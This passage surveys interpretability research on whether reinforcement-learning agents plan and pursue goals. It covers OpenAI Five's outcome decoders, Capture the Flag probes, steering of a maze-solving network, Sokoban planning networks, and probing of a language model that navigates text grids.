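OpenAI Five trained on 34-second segments of games that were still in progress, so the training program often needed a label before anyone knew whether the tower would fall. In those cases, it calculated the label from the decoder's own prediction at the end of the segment. Suppose a tower falls 50 seconds after a segment begins, or 16 seconds after it ends. A good decoder outputs about 0.88 at the end of the segment. Multiplying this by γ once for each of the segment's 256 steps gives 0.66 at the start, the same label it would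 have had if the outcome were known. A new decoder's predictions are poor, but segments in which a tower falls correct them, and the corrections gradually spread to earlier moments.

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games, counting an output above a threshold as a prediction that the event would happen. The decoders could correctly predict events further ahead when they used hidden states from later in training. Predictions of the team's own objectives reached their best accuracy after about 10,000 of the network's 56,000 versions, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until the end of training. Raiman and colleagues concluded that OpenAI Five planned objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

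In the first of the two games against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map. Fifty-five seconds later, the team was about to carry it out, and the decoders were also predicting attacks on towers inside the enemy base, which began 29 seconds after that. In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the edge of the enemy base, but the prediction faded when an enemy hero came to defend the tower.

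### Predicting what nobody intends

That last episode could reflect a changed prediction rather than an abandoned plan. A spectator with no plan for the tower would also have stopped expecting it to fall when a defender arrived.

Successfully predicting an event from OpenAI Five's hidden state is not enough to show that the agent planned it. The same method, applied to the same hidden state, also predicted that the enemy would destroy the team's buildings and that a hero would die. OpenAI Five presumably intended neither, since the reward function penalised death and the opposing team's gains. In one episode, the decoder predicted a hero's death, but the hero narrowly escaped.

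The hidden state could also allow good predictions simply because it describes the game. If five heroes are walking towards a damaged tower, an observer can predict that they will probably attack it without access to the hidden state. Raiman and colleagues compared hidden states from different stages of training, but they did not train decoders on the network's raw inputs to measure how much the hidden state added. Their measure of how far ahead the network planned also used only predictions that came true. A decoder could score well on it by predicting early that a tower would fall, just because such towers usually fall.

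Still, the decoders give an observer more information than the value function's single number, because they separate a likely kill from a likely death. Raiman and colleagues suggest using these predictions to interpret a hero's movement. A running hero is probably escaping if its predicted chance of death falls, and probably attacking if its predicted chance of a kill rises.

Berner and colleagues describe two more attacks from the first game against OG. In one, two heroes attacked a tower until human players chased them away. The predicted probability that they would help destroy it fell to zero, and creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later. The decoder was evidently predicting whether the heroes would take part rather than whether the tower would fall.

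The other attack comes close to testing whether a hero wants to destroy a tower or just deal damage. All five heroes were attacking a tower that was about to fall when a few defenders arrived. Most of the heroes left the tower and chased the defenders a fair distance. This is evidence that they weren't set on destroying the tower, but a long chase is not an obvious way to deal the most damage in the next few seconds either. The heroes may have wanted the kills, or they may have been making it safe to return to the tower.

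### The probability of winning

The win-probability output had a simpler label, which was 1 if the team went on to win and 0 if it lost, however far away the end of the game was. OpenAI added this output in June 2018 and soon also used it to choose heroes. To do this, OpenAI created an artificial opening frame for each of 11 million possible match-ups and looked for the heroes that gave OpenAI Five the best predicted chance of winning.

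OpenAI Five made these estimates before its three games of August 2018 against mostly former professionals:

| Game | Estimated chance of winning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Won in 22 minutes |
| 2 | 76.2% | Won in 25 minutes |
| 3, with heroes chosen by the audience to make it lose | 2.9% | Lost in 36 minutes |

Human observers had thought the match-up in the first game was about even. If all three games had been even, the probability of these results would have been 12.5%, compared with 70% if the network's estimates were right. This is modest evidence that the network's estimates reflected the strength of the heroes, but it might have won the first two games because it was the stronger team.

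Like the other predictions, these estimates are limited as evidence of intent, because the network can expect an outcome without trying to bring it about. Before the third game, it estimated a 97.1% chance of losing, but that does not mean it was trying to lose. It played on, and at one point its estimated chance of winning reached 17%.

A network can also make such estimates for a game it isn't playing. Berner and colleagues replayed OpenAI Five's first game against OG to successive versions of OpenAI's second agent, Rerun. The later versions produced nearly the same estimates as OpenAI Five had during the game, including a drop when OpenAI Five unexpectedly lost three heroes. Rerun chose none of the moves, so its estimates could not have reflected a plan behind them.

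These estimates came from training on self-play and may be less reliable against other opponents. Later in August 2018, OpenAI Five lost two games to top players, though OpenAI said it had maintained "a good chance of winning" for the first 20 to 35 minutes.

### What Capture the Flag agents keep track of

Jaderberg and colleagues used decoders only to find out what information about the game their agents' networks held. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had the flag, and asked each about five moments between 20 frames in the past and 20 frames in the future. For each of the resulting 200 questions, they trained a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. A probe this simple can compute little itself, so a correct answer is better evidence that the network had already computed it.

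The probe for whether both flags were "stray" (dropped away from their bases) scored 91% on the full agent and 70% on an agent trained by self-play. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random moment when the answer is yes above a random moment when it is no, so guessing would score 50%. Jaderberg and colleagues also ran the probes on a network with random parameters, because even an untrained network passes on some information from the screen.

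Some individual neurons, which are single numbers in the network's internal state, tracked important facts about the game. One was active only when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. After 45,000 training games this information was spread over many neurons, but by about 200,000 games one neuron was enough to recover it.

Knowing what information an agent has can rule out some explanations of its play. An agent that has no information about whether its teammate is carrying the flag can't be tagging opponents to protect a flag carrier. The neuron shows that the full agent had this information, so it may have been tagging opponents for that reason. But an agent with the same neuron could also tag every opponent it sees, whether or not a teammate has the flag.

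### Moving the cheese inside the network

Researchers can show that a network uses a piece of information by altering that information and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* reports such a test on the mouse that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner where the cheese used to be.

About halfway through the mouse's network, its internal numbers form 128 grids, called channels, each with 16 by 16 positions that correspond to places in the maze. The researchers looked at pictures of these channels and found 11 that were active at the location of the cheese. They replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with those from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the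 cheese was in the same place. This suggests that the channels affect the mouse mainly through the location of the cheese, though the 11% shows that they carry something else too.

The researchers could also steer the mouse by setting one of 32,768 numbers to a high value. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. It was harder to steer the mouse to places far from the route to the top-right corner.

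The researchers describe the channels as representations of a goal. They could equally be the network's record of where the cheese is, which is closer to a belief. Changing that belief would redirect a mouse that wants cheese in the same way, without changing what it wants. The altered mouse sometimes ignored the false location, much as the normal mouse sometimes ignores real cheese, and this fits a change of belief well. The experiment shows that the location of the cheese influences the mouse's route, but the claim that the mouse often tries to reach the cheese is still an inference from where it goes.

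### Plans for pushing boxes

Researchers have found stronger evidence of plans in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. These networks are recurrent, like OpenAI Five's, and have no built-in simulator for trying out moves. Their hidden state is arranged in grids that match the squares of the level.

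In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that such a network plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To find the plans, they trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction it would next do each. The probes did far better with the network's hidden state than with the raw picture of the level. The work on OpenAI Five did not include this comparison.

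The predictions, drawn as arrows on the level, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes changed before the agent acted on them, for example when a box could not get through. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the predicted routes became more accurate, which suggests the network was still working on its plan.

They then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. At squares on the short route, they added to the hidden state the pattern that the probe had learned for "never", and at the start of the long route they added the pattern for the direction leading into it. An attempt succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size:

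| Layer altered | Agent's route: learned pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: learned pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control is important because random interference alone often sent the agent the long way round. The learned patterns did much better, particularly in the last layer, so the network was using the information the probes had found.

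Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder version of this test on standard difficult levels. By their definition, a network causally represents a plan if a simple model can extract its future actions from the hidden state, and if altering the hidden state changes those actions as the simple model predicts. They measured the two parts separately:

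| What the probe predicts | Accuracy of prediction (F₁, out of 100) | Alterations that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the one for the agent's direction, but using either probe to alter the hidden state had little effect. A probe can therefore predict a future event well without giving researchers any real control over it, and the same may be true of OpenAI Five's decoders.

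The researchers' probe could predict the boxes' movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and altering its prediction changed the action about half the time. Many of the failures occurred when the new direction would have got a box stuck. When the researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of the three other directions worked, the rate rose to 82.5%. If they forced a worse plan on the network and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better one and followed that. This suggests that the network's behaviour is directed at solving the level and that a particular route is only a means to that end.

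A network may use information even when altering that information doesn't change its behaviour, since the researchers may have altered it badly. Here they had changed the hidden state at one square, while the rest of it still contained the old plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later altered the same kind of network without using probes. They examined all 96 channels by hand and found many that directly represented movement in one direction. Altering the channels for the agent's movement produced a different move 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe on the same measure. Altering those for box movement did so 86.3% of the time.

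The highest score, 99.7%, came from channels that represent only the agent's next move. Changing any number close enough to the network's output will change the action, so a strong causal effect is evidence of a plan only if the representation also concerns the more distant future. To test for that, the researchers erased what certain channels had carried over from the previous step. Doing this to the 59 channels that held routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Part of the gap comes from erasing more channels, but erasing only 37 of the route channels still caused a drop of 41.3%.

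They could also explain much of how the network plans. It starts short stretches of route at the boxes and targets and extends them square by square from both ends. When a stretch runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for an alternative. Where routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers made the route-extending connections 1.4 times as strong, which enabled a network trained on 10-by-10 levels to solve a 40-by-40 level.

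It is less clear whether the network compares plans by how good they are. Bush and colleagues interpret the abandoned routes as signs of evaluation. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and couldn't find one, though they have low confidence that none exists. So a network can have a plan in a fairly strict sense without any known mesa-objective, meaning an explicit goal that it scores its options against.

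The same kind of test could help with OpenAI Five, though Raiman and colleagues did not try it. Researchers could alter a hero's hidden state until the decoder predicted that the hero would help destroy a tower, then check whether the hero went there. They could do the same with the prediction of death. If the network uses both predictions, the hero should approach the tower in the first case and retreat from danger in the second, so its movement would indicate whether it pursues or avoids the predicted outcome. Researchers would again need to make random changes of the same size as a control.

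### Comparing moves with decoded beliefs

Arghal and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence in a study of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received a text grid showing walls, its own position and a goal square, and chose one step at a time. Unlike OpenAI Five, it was told its goal.

The researchers first compared the agent's moves with the shortest routes. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key first. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of games, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

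They then trained a decoder to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal numbers just before the model began to reason in writing. The decoder identified about 70% to 75% of the squares correctly. It placed the model and the goal near their true positions, though often not exactly, and recovered the walls poorly.

On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one. If the reconstruction is accurate, the model was heading for the goal when it made these moves but had its own position or the goal's slightly wrong. From behaviour alone, each of these moves would look like evidence that the model was not pursuing the goal.

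Some of these matches could be coincidental. In a grid with few walls, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so a small error in the reconstruction can easily make a wrong move look right. The share of mistakes explained in this way was highest, at 88.4%, in the grids with the fewest walls and lowest, at 37.4%, in the most maze-like grids. Overall, the real grid explained more of the model's moves (about 87%) than the reconstruction did (82.5%). Arghal and colleagues got better results by allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes more moves count as correct.

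The model's internal state also contained traces of plans. A decoder predicting the model's next ten moves at once got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the written reasoning and 66.5% after it. The best result for getting all of the first five moves right was 7.3%, from before the reasoning. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1% of the time, but a decoder that had learned only that routes often continue in a straight line would also beat that.

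Attempts to change the model's behaviour through its internal numbers were less successful. The researchers replaced these numbers with ones from a grid in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. This affected the model's choice of move only when they replaced the numbers in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed from the grid is much like giving it another grid. The model may act on the reconstructed grid, but no one has yet altered that grid alone and produced the corresponding mistake.
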